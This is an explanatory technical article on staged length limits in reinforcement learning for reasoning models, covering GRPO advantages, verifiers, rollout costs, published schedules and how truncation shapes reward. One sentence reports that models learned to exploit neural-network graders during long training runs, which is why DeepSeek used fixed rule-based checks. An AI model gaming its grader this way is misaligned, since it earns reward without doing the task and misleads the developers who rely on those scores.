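# Staged response-length and context-length curricula in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

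## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the limit on response length

In a staged length curriculum, developers train a language model by reinforcement learning and change the maximum response length in steps. They usually raise it, for example from about 8,000 tokens to 24,000 or 32,000. Several teams building open reasoning models adopted this practice in 2025, mostly to save computing time. Their experiments gave conflicting results on whether it also produces a better model than using one long limit throughout training.

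A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Chains of thought for competition mathematics are long. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of more than 10,000 tokens per problem for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. These are small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its large model R1, and many of the training runs in this literature start from them.

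Reinforcement learning can train a model to write out long reasoning without giving it examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its average response also grew steadily longer, although no term in the reward favoured length.

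### The training loop and the verifier

Developers collect prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. At each training step, the model samples several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. Sampling is random, so 16 rollouts for one problem take different routes, and some may end in the right answer. A program called the verifier scores the rollouts, and the optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable. The updated model then responds to the next batch of prompts.

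*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pair of verifiers. The mathematics verifier uses a symbolic algebra package to test whether the boxed answer that follows the working matches the reference answer, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The code verifier runs the model's program on a full set of test cases and gives 1 if the program passes every one within the time limit and 0 otherwise. Neither verifier checks the working. A truncated response, one that hits the length limit before it reaches an answer, ordinarily scores 0.

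Guo and colleagues chose fixed rules of this kind over a neural network that grades responses because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs. These rules limit the method to tasks with a checkable result.

### Group relative policy optimization

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that second model and uses the average of the group. If a prompt has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

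A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 the result depends only on the share p of rollouts that are correct. A correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of 16 this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
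| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none in the group |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call such groups degenerate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and point out that they take as much computation to generate as any other group. They also become more common as a model learns to solve its training problems. Chen and colleagues dealt with this late in training by removing prompts that the model already solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts. He and colleagues left zero-advantage groups out of the batch.

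Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone success or a lone failure a very large advantage, as the table shows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases. Some later variants leave the division out.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout contains 3,000 tokens of unproductive reasoning before the right answer, the update reinforces those tokens too. The original GRPO formula also averages first over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so a token in a long response carries less weight than a token in a short one. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, explains that the update therefore favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones. Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues instead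 average over all tokens together, which removes this weighting.

### Why every run needs a limit

A model ends its response by producing a special end marker, but it may never produce one. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often open reasoning models fall into repetition on contest problems. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times. With random sampling turned off, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that had supplied its training examples. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

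Reinforcement learning samples responses with some randomness, and Pipis and colleagues found that most of the looping disappears under those conditions, though the small models still wrote longer responses than the larger one. Newer models still loop sometimes. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), a study of turning written descriptions into engineering designs, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until it ran out of room in 8.5% to 10% of samples. A training run that waited for such a response to end on its own could stall, so developers set a length limit and stop any response that reaches it.

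The limit on response length has changed a great deal. The 2024 *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 responses per question and allowed each up to 1,024 tokens. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run sampled 16 responses per question and allowed each up to 32,768 tokens for most of its training.

### Why generation dominates the cost

Chen and colleagues report that generating rollouts took around 80% of training time. Other measurements vary with the workload. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with longer chains of thought, and they cite reports of over 90% for very long outputs.

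Long responses are slow to generate partly because a model produces tokens one at a time. For each token, the hardware must fetch the model's weights and its stored record of the text so far, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of this fetching as the main constraint. Rollouts generated in parallel can use the same fetch of the weights, so generation is less efficient when only a few long rollouts remain.

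The stragglers matter because, in the standard synchronous set-up, the update cannot start until the last rollout in the batch has finished. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives an example with a 7-billion-parameter model. Half of the responses finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds, so roughly two thirds of the time was spent waiting for the last 1% of responses.

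Other models show the same pattern. In *APRIL* (2025), more than half of the responses ended within a few thousand tokens, while a long tail ran close to the maximum (32,768 tokens on one dataset). *Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a training record from ByteDance and found that in most steps a few responses reached the limit while the majority stayed far below it. That run took 11 days to complete 385 steps on 128 graphics processors.

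The length limit directly controls how long each training step takes, because it caps the time spent waiting for the longest response. In the baseline measurements of *TAILROLL* (2026), a training step on contest mathematics took about 976 seconds under a lower limit and 3,135 seconds after the limit rose to 16K tokens. At the higher limit, a tenth of the responses ran to 15,840 tokens or more, so some were still being cut off.

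Asynchronous systems also shorten the wait by starting the next update before the slowest rollouts finish, but the model then trains on responses that an older version of it generated. A short limit should save less time on such a system because fewer processors sit idle until the slowest rollouts finish, although it still reduces the number of tokens generated.

### A schedule in stages

Chen and colleagues trained their 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics with a limit of 8K tokens, then 16K, then 24K, then 32K. They took the idea from earlier work on small models, notably DeepScaleR, which went from 8K to 16K to 24K. The alternative is single-stage training, which keeps one limit throughout. "K" means roughly a thousand tokens. In their later training on code, for example, the limits were 24,000 and 32,768.

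The first stage of this schedule sets a limit below the 10,000 or more tokens that the starting models average on contest problems, so many responses cannot finish unless they become shorter. The limit at test time is set separately. Chen and colleagues evaluated their models with a limit of 32,768 tokens, four times that of the first stage, and a model trained under a short limit may well exceed it when the evaluation limit is higher.

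Other settings changed along with the length limit. Chen and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts per prompt in the 8K stage and 16 afterwards, and they introduced harder problems at 24K and 32K. A gain between the first and last stages could come from any of these changes, so a finished recipe is weak evidence about the effect of the length schedule alone. Isolating that effect requires runs that differ in little besides the schedule.

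### What "context length" means

Papers use "context length" for three quantities: the length of the input (the prompt and any accompanying documents), the length of the output (which for a reasoning model includes the chain of thought), and the sum of the two. The sum has to fit in the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes in its discussion of long inputs that every token of reasoning takes up room in that window.

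Context length covers both the question and the response. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), the models had a context length of 4K tokens and could write up to 3K, which left about 1K for the question. When contest problems are a few hundred tokens long and the limit is 24K, the response length and the context length are nearly equal, which is probably why authors use the terms interchangeably. He et al. write "context length T" for the point at which they cut a response off, and the survey by Zhang et al. covers the maximum length of responses under the heading "Context Length". Here "length limit" always means the most tokens a model may write in one response during training. A schedule that raises this limit is a different intervention from one that lengthens the documents a model reads, even where a paper describes both as extending the context.

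"Clip ratio" is similarly confusing because it has two unrelated meanings. He and colleagues use it for the truncation rate, the share of rollouts that the limit cuts off, while Guo and colleagues use it for a GRPO setting that restrains how far one update can move the model.

### The benchmarks

Most of the results come from two tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a high-school contest with two 15-problem papers a year, and every answer is a number. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems sorted by publication date. A program grades the model's code by running it on test cases.

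A year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a difference of two or three points between training schedules should be treated with caution. Researchers average over many attempts at each problem (Chen and colleagues use 64), which reduces the noise from variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

Training on mathematics alone raised the scores of Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 55.5% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 and from 37.6% to 44.4% on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's o4-mini already scored 93.4% on the same AIME set in 2025, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Scores in this literature mostly come from small 2025 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They are useful for comparing training schedules but do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

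## The schedules that published recipes have used

### The DeepScaleR run

Most staged length curricula for reasoning models follow a pattern that Luo, Tan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set in February 2025 with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the R1-Distill models, with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems from the AIME (1984 to 2023), the easier AMC contests and two existing collections. They removed duplicates and dropped problems whose answers only another language model could grade, because such grading slows training and adds noise to the reward.

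Each training step used 128 prompts. The other settings changed by stage:

| Length limit | Training steps | A100 processors | Rollouts per prompt | AIME 2024 accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 0 to 1,040 | 8 | 8 | 33% |
| 16K | 1,040 to 1,520 | 32 | 16 | 38% |
| 24K | 1,520 to roughly 1,700 | 32 | 16 | 43% |

The accuracy column corrects an apparent error in the model card. The copy that seokhyun posted as *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* lists a rise from 22.9% to 33% at 8K, from 33% to 43% at 16K, and from 38% to 43% at 24K, but the second stage cannot have ended at 43% if the third began at 38%. The DeepScaleR team's later card, Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, gives 33%, 38% and 43% for the three stages, so the 16K stage almost certainly ended at 38%.

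The step counts in the public training log are unreliable. According to the notes in the code repository, *DeepScaleR* (2025), a data-migration bug compressed the 8K run from 1,600 steps to between 400 and 500 recorded steps. The 16K stage began at step 1,040, so the team apparently let the 8K run continue past that point and then went back to an earlier checkpoint.

The starting model scored 28.8% in the final evaluation but 22.9% at the beginning of the 8K stage. The team probably measured the lower score under the 8K limit, where a truncated response counts as wrong. If so, part of the first stage's 10-point gain came from responses becoming short enough to finish, and the gain over the starting model's score with a longer limit was closer to 4 points. Each later stage added about 5 points, or one and a half problems out of 30. The final model scored 43.1%, compared with 40.0% for OpenAI's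 o1-preview.

The exact timing of the switches does not seem to matter much. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview Reproduce* used the same three limits for 560, 250 and 190 steps and averaged 56.4 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for the original. A second reproduction, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview-Reproduce*, ran for 580, 430 and 430 steps and averaged 56.7.

Luo and colleagues called their lengthening scheme novel, and it has few precursors. DeepSeek raised the length limit once, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, late in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, but it had not published those settings when DeepScaleR came out. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (January 2025) describes a length penalty for producing models with shorter reasoning, which changes the reward without changing the length limit.

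### What the cost claim measures

Luo and colleagues report that their run used 3,800 A100 hours and cost about $4,500. They estimate that directly replicating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of the same size, with about 8,000 steps at a length limit of 32K tokens or more, would take at least 70,000 hours, or 18.4 times as many. They attribute the difference to both the distilled starting model and the staged increases in the length limit, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

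The replication would take 70,000 hours for 8,000 steps, or 8.75 hours per step. DeepScaleR ran for about 1,700 steps at 2.2 hours per step. At the replication's rate, 1,700 steps would have taken about 15,000 hours. DeepScaleR therefore used fewer hours by a factor of about 4.7 because it ran for fewer steps, and by a further factor of about 3.9 because each step took fewer hours.

The run probably needed fewer steps mainly because its starting model already wrote long chains of thought and solved 28.8% of AIME 2024 problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to develop long reasoning during training. The 3,800 hours exclude the computing time used to train R1 and to fine-tune the small model on R1's output.

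Staging does not account for all of the remaining factor of 3.9 either. DeepScaleR never trained above 24K, so even a single-stage run at that limit would have used less compute per step than the replication. It also sampled only 8 rollouts per prompt in the first stage, which gave about 30% fewer rollouts over the whole run than sampling 16 throughout. That saving is unrelated to length. Based on these numbers, the schedule itself reduced the run's compute by perhaps a factor of two or three, or more if it also reduced the number of steps the model needed.

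### Schedules since DeepScaleR

Other teams adopted staging within months. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 as its inspiration and gives training efficiency as the main reason for staging. The Skywork-OR1 team (He and colleagues) also concluded that stages save computation early without limiting later progress. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, went from 4K to 8K to 16K and reports that its team arrived at staging independently of the Skywork team.

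Not every recipe used stages. Zhang and colleagues list two well-known ones from early 2025 that kept a single length limit: Light-R1 at 24K tokens and DAPO at 16K. Responses settled at around 9K tokens in Light-R1 and 5K in DAPO, so a typical response fit well within the limit.

The table lists staged schedules by date. The recipes trained models on mathematics or a mixture of reasoning tasks, except for DeepCoder, which used programming problems.

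| Model (developer) | Date | Starting model | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B (Berkeley) | February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8K, 16K, 24K |
| DeepCoder-14B (Berkeley) | April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16K, 32K |
| Skywork-OR1 (Skywork) | May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | in stages, up to 32K |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B and 14B (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 14B | 8K, 16K, 24K, 32K |
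| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | June 2025 | MiniMax's own 456-billion-parameter model | 40K, then in steps to 80K |
| Magistral (Mistral) | June 2025 | Mistral's own model | 16K, 24K, 32K |
| POLARIS-4B | June 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 40K, 48K, 52K |
| MiroMind-M1-32B (MiroMind) | July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16K, 32K, 48K |
| MiroMind-M1-7B (MiroMind) | July 2025 | MiroMind's fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16K, 32K |
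| rStar2-Agent-14B (Microsoft) | August 2025 | Qwen3-14B-Base, fine-tuned without long reasoning | 8K, 12K, 12K |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on long reasoning | 24K, 32K, 40K |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | January 2026 | Mistral's own fine-tuned model | 32K, 80K |
| ZAYA1-8B (Zyphra) | 2026 | Zyphra's own model, fine-tuned on long reasoning | 65K, 82K |
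| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | June 2026 | Microsoft AI's own model, with no earlier training on reasoning | 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K, 128K |

MAI-Thinking-1 is by far the largest of the 2026 models here, with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active per token. Microsoft AI (2026) used more than 5 million mathematics, science and programming problems for the longest of the model's three specialised reinforcement learning runs. The length limit rose sixteenfold over the schedule, compared with threefold for DeepScaleR and about 25% for ZAYA1-8B.

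A recipe may stage only part of the training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade on mathematics in stages, then on code in a single stage with a limit between 44K and 48K.

### When developers end a stage

Developers decide when to raise the limit by watching accuracy, response length and the truncation rate. The DeepScaleR run raised its limit from 8K after accuracy had stopped improving, responses had begun to lengthen again, and more of them were hitting the limit.

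Microsoft's rStar2-Agent team ended its 8K stage after 300 steps, when training reward and test accuracy had both levelled off and the truncation rate had settled at around 10%. Li and colleagues started the next stage once response length stopped growing. Accuracy and length can level off together, as Chen and colleagues observed in their 16K stage, in which case switching on either one gives about the same switching point.

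Truncation rates are harder to interpret, because some teams raise the limit when the rate is low and others when it is high. NVIDIA treated the first stage of Nemotron-Cascade as a compression stage. The 24K limit initially cut off 30% to 50% of responses, and training brought this down to about 15% in around 100 steps. A stage lasted 100 to 200 steps, depending on how quickly the rate fell to 10%. A low rate meant that the model had adapted and was ready for a longer limit. *Ministral 3* (2026) instead raised its limit from 32K to 80K because too many responses were still being truncated, and reports that the change improved performance on the hardest problems. Developers can therefore use the truncation rate to time an increase only after deciding whether the stage should shorten the reasoning or just make training use less compute.

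Adding more stages does not always help. *FastCuRL (2025)*, which tries length limits in other orders, reports that the variety of the model's sampled responses collapsed in a third stage at 24K.

### What else changes at a switch

Most teams also change other settings when they switch between stages. DeepScaleR doubled the number of rollouts per prompt at its first switch, and AceReason-Nemotron later did the same. The POLARIS developers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to keep rollouts varied as training went on. The Confucius3-Math team replaced GRPO with a version of DAPO, itself a modification of GRPO, when it went from 4K to 8K.

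When recipes change something else along with the length limit, they often add harder problems. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) trained on medium-difficulty problems until accuracy levelled off, then added harder problems, raised the length limit to 24K tokens, left truncated responses out of the update and removed a term that encouraged varied output. This improved performance more than continuing the first stage did. As with AceReason-Nemotron, any of these changes could account for the gain.

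The rStar2-Agent run separates the effect of harder problems from that of a longer limit better than most, because its third stage removed easy problems but kept the limit at 12K. The model writes and runs Python code while it reasons. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 72.1% in the first stage, at 8K, and to 77.0% in the second, at 12K. By then the model was solving more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt, which left little to learn from. For the third stage, the team removed the problems that the model solved in all 8 attempts, leaving 17,300 of the original 42,000. Accuracy rose to 80.6%, and the average response grew from 6K to 8K tokens.

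Harder problems can therefore lengthen responses and raise scores without any change in the limit, although the team also raised the maximum number of code-execution rounds from 10 to 15, so the problems may not account for all of the increase. If a schedule introduces harder problems and a higher limit together, the limit will tend to look more effective than it was.

Some teams also change how they score long responses from one stage to the next. In Nemotron-Cascade's 24K stage, NVIDIA left truncated responses out of the update because giving so many of them zero reward made training unstable. It did give them zero reward in the 32K stage, to keep length under control. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 with a length penalty that was stricter on easy problems, then removed it for the 128K stage so that the model could explore the hardest problems at length.

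The MiroMind-M1-32B schedule is the cleanest in the table because Li and colleagues held every other training setting constant across its three stages. They also ran a single-stage version of their 7-billion-parameter model, so theirs is one of the few recipes with a direct comparison.

### From 8K towards longer starting limits

Starting limits have risen since early 2025. DeepScaleR and AceReason-Nemotron began at 8K. POLARIS-4B and MiniMax-M1 began at 40K in June 2025, and ZAYA1-8B at 65K in 2026. NVIDIA built Nemotron-Cascade on its AceReason-Nemotron recipe but started at three times the limit.

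The main reason is that the starting models write more. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron-Cascade partly on responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1 that reasons at greater length. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the fine-tuned models failed to finish 15% to 20% of their AIME responses even with 32K tokens. A 24K limit was already tight for them, and an 8K limit would have cut off far more responses. For the 14-billion-parameter version, which was already accurate, NVIDIA began at 28K to avoid losing accuracy in the first stage, then went straight to 40K.

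ZAYA1-8B also wrote long responses in its first stage of reinforcement learning, with a median of about 17,600 tokens. Nine in ten were shorter than about 30,000 tokens, so the 65K limit affected few of them. Zyphra kept that limit for only the first half of a 232-step warm-up, and nearly all of the training that followed used the higher limit. By contrast, DeepScaleR began with a limit below its starting model's usual response length and spent more than half of its steps at that limit.

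A short initial limit remains practical for models that have not yet learned to reason at length. The rStar2-Agent starting model wrote only about 1,000 tokens per response, well under its 8K limit. Microsoft AI also used an 8K limit when it began reinforcement learning on MAI-Thinking-1 in 2026, although other developers were then starting at several times that length, because the model had no earlier exposure to written reasoning. Both models could lengthen their reasoning within 8K, whereas DeepScaleR's starting model had to shorten its reasoning to fit the same limit.

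## How a length limit changes the reward signal

A length limit changes which responses can earn a reward. If r(x, y) is the reward that response y to prompt x would earn with unlimited room, the reward under a limit of T tokens is

r_T(x, y) = r(x, y) if y has at most T tokens, and 0 if y is longer.

A truncated response scores 0 whether it would have reached a wrong answer or was a few hundred tokens short of the right one. The calculations below assume that the recipe keeps truncated responses in the update.

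### Finishing and being right

He and colleagues worked out what training maximises under this rule. For a single prompt, let p be the probability that a response finishes within T tokens, and q the share of finished responses that are correct. A response finishes with probability p and then earns q on average. Otherwise it earns nothing, so the expected reward is

p × q + (1 − p) × 0 = p × q

and training maximises the average of this product over all prompts. The reward can therefore rise because the model finishes more often or because its finished answers are better.

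A model that finishes 60% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases gets an average reward of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. If it learns to finish 95% of the time but is right in only 55% of those cases, its average reward rises by about a quarter, to 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52, even though its finished answers are less accurate. At that finishing rate, the reward would be higher than before as long as the accuracy of finished answers stayed above about 44%.

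During training, improving accuracy overtakes finishing more responses as the more effective way to raise reward. At the starting point, raising the share of responses that finish within the limit by one percentage point adds 0.70 points of reward, and raising accuracy by one point adds 0.60. At the end point, the same increases add 0.55 and 0.95 points. Once most responses fit within the limit, further gains have to come mainly from accuracy.

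A fall in q doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons worse. In the example, if the 60% of responses that always finished are still right 70% of the time, q falls to 55% when the additional 35% are right about 30% of the time. Those additional responses are likely to be less accurate because responses that used to overrun probably come mostly from harder problems. Training logs usually pool responses from many problems, so they can show this effect. He et al. began their 8K stage with about 40% of responses truncated, and over the first 100 steps the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply while overall training accuracy rose. Some of that fall may reflect a change in which problems the finished responses came from.

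### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose a model in GRPO training generates eight rollouts for one problem. Three are correct, at 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens. Two more would be correct if they could run to 9,000 and 12,000 tokens. The other three are wrong.

Under an 8K limit, the group has three rewards of 1 and five of 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each short correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29. The other five each get −0.375/0.484 = −0.77, including the two long rollouts that were cut off before they reached the right answer. Under a 16K limit, five rewards are 1 and three are 0. The mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is unchanged, and the two long rollouts each get +0.77.

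In the 8K run, the update makes the first 8,000 tokens of each long rollout less probable, including any sound reasoning they contain. These tokens also make up a large part of the update if the recipe averages over all tokens together, as He and colleagues do. The two truncated rollouts supply 16,000 tokens, and the three correct ones supply 15,000.

The pressure to write less depends on how many rollouts succeed within the limit, so a short limit exerts the most pressure on problems the model already solves quickly. If all eight rollouts would be correct but two run past 8K tokens, the two long ones get an advantage of −1.73 and the six short ones get +0.58. Without the limit, this group would have contributed nothing to the update, so the learning signal is purely about length. On a harder problem whose only correct solutions take more than 8K tokens, all eight rewards and advantages are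 0, so the model learns neither to shorten its answers nor to solve the problem.

This pressure can appear even when the limit is fairly high. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes two models, trained with a plain reward for correct answers, whose responses grew until they reached a limit of about 14,000 tokens. The truncation rate then levelled off below 100%, which the paper attributes to the limit acting as an implicit length penalty.

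### How many correct answers a cut removes

In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation makes a correct response fail verification. They took responses of up to 8K tokens from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, cut them at 4K and reran the same verifier. About 29% of the previously correct responses failed. Most of these had lost only the boxed answer or the last steps of an otherwise correct derivation.

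The 29% is a share of correct responses, so the share of zero rewards that are undeserved also depends on how often the model is right. If it solved half of its problems at 8K, the cut would turn 14.5 of every 100 responses from correct to failed, in addition to the 50 that were already wrong. Undeserved zeros would then make up a little over a fifth of all zeros. The share would be higher on easier problems, because fewer responses would be wrong to begin with.

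The figure also comes from cutting finished responses short, using a model that had not yet trained at 4K. As the model adapts to the limit, fewer of its responses should exceed it, so the share should fall. Wang and colleagues suspect that these mislabelled responses caused the unstable accuracy they saw later in 4K training. The measurement makes that plausible but does not establish it.

Penalizing a response that runs a few steps over the limit provides some useful information, because the response would have succeeded with slightly less checking or repetition. But GRPO applies the negative advantage to every token, so the update discourages the essential steps as much as the unnecessary ones.

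### A limit compared with a discount

An older way to favour quick success in reinforcement learning is to discount the reward. Discounting multiplies the reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step taken, so the reward shrinks smoothly with length. If a correct answer loses half its value every 8,000 tokens, γ is about 0.99991 and a correct answer of L tokens earns 2^(−L/8,000).

| Length of a correct answer | Reward under an 8K limit | Reward if it halves every 8,000 tokens |
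|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.71 |
| 7,900 tokens | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8,100 tokens | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12,000 tokens | 0 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 tokens | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the limit, a correct 7,900-token answer gets the same reward as a correct 4,000-token one, but with 200 more tokens it would get none. The limit still creates some incentive to stay well below it, because length varies between rollouts and a model that averages 7,000 tokens will often run over. The discount always gives the shorter of two correct answers a higher reward, but it has no cutoff, and a long correct answer still gets more than a wrong one.

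Applying both rules to the group of eight gives these advantages:

| Rollout | 8K limit | 16K limit | Halving every 8,000 tokens | Halving every 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1.29 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1.29 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
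| Correct, 12,000 tokens | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Each wrong rollout | −0.77 | −1.29 | −1.21 | −1.27 |

With the steeper discount, the 12,000-token rollout has an advantage close to zero, so the update barely reinforces it. In a group with more short correct answers, its advantage would be negative. A discount can therefore also discourage correct reasoning, but it does so gradually and always gives a correct answer a higher reward than a wrong one.

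### What raising the limit does

Raising the limit from 8K to 16K reverses the sign for the two long rollouts. It also raises p before any further training, because responses that used to hit the limit can now finish. Some of the jump in training reward when the stage changes therefore comes from the change in scoring. Among responses that fit within the new limit, the reward no longer depends on whether a response uses 4,000 tokens or 12,000.

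The equivalent change to a discount makes the reward halve every 16,000 tokens instead of every 8,000. All correct answers then earn more, and the percentage increase is larger for longer ones. A 4,000-token answer earns 19% more and a 12,000-token answer earns 68% more. Shorter correct answers still earn more than longer ones, but the preference for them is weaker.

A length limit and a length discount differ most on problems that the model can solve only with long responses. Under an 8K limit, a problem whose solutions all take 12,000 tokens gives no signal until the limit is raised to 16K. Under a discount, the same problem gives a signal from the start, provided that the model has enough tokens to finish. GRPO also cancels much of the discount on such problems, because it rescales rewards within each group. If all the correct answers have the same length, their advantages are the same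 as with no discount. However, allowing long responses takes a lot of compute. A discount does not stop a response that never ends, so a run still needs a hard limit and has to generate such responses up to it. An 8K limit saves computing time from the first step, whereas a discount saves it only after the model has learned to write less.

In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) divide the length limit by the average number of tokens the model takes to reach a correct solution. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, the learning signal was negligible when this ratio was below about 0.8 and strongest when it was around 1.5 to 1.8. They also trained models with GRPO for a fixed number of steps under different limits. Accuracy rose sharply as the ratio approached 1 and levelled off beyond about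 1.5.

For a problem that takes 12,000 tokens on average, the ratio of the limit to the average length is 0.67 at 8K and 1.33 at 16K. For a problem that takes 4,000 tokens, the ratio is 2 at 8K, so raising the limit should add little. The ratio also rises if the model learns to solve the same problem in fewer tokens, so training under a short limit can make some solutions fit without raising the limit.

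These thresholds are rough guides for the long chains of thought in staged recipes. The theory assumes that earlier solutions earn a higher reward, and Wachi and colleagues leave the ordinary 0-or-1 reward as an open problem. The theory also does not cover problems that the model cannot solve at any length.

### Discounts in reasoning models

Few researchers have tried discounting on reasoning models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and says that discounting is largely unexplored as a way to control length. An early proposal, in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), was to train with several discount rates and pair each with an instruction, such as "Work as quickly as possible" for a steep one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar method in a released model, but the method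 subtracts a length penalty from the reward instead of multiplying the reward by a discount. The penalty per token is larger when the user asks for less effort.

The most direct test is by Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning and trained with GRPO. Their theoretical argument starts from an approximation. If a model succeeds with probability s, and its successful responses average L tokens, then for γ close to 1 the expected discounted reward is roughly

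s × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

When 1 − γ is small enough, differences in s outweigh differences in L, so the best strategy is the most accurate one. Length matters only when choosing between equally accurate strategies.

How small 1 − γ must be depends on the problem. Suppose a model can either write 16,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time or write 4,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time. If the reward halves every 8,000 tokens, the long strategy earns 0.23 on average and the short one 0.42, so training favours the less accurate strategy. The long strategy earns more only if the reward takes more than about 20,500 tokens to halve. An 8K limit also favours the short strategy, because the long one earns 0 and the short one 0.60, but under a 16K limit the long strategy earns 0.90.

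Discounting reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average response on the MATH benchmark from 491 tokens to 385, while accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. Phi-4's responses on AIME 2025 fell from 1,264 tokens to 800, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 19%, a gain of less than two problems. Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted run's training accuracy, which partly explains the similar scores. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, stronger discounts shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. All these responses are far shorter than those staged schedules are used for, and the runs kept hard limits of 786 to 4,096 tokens alongside discounting.

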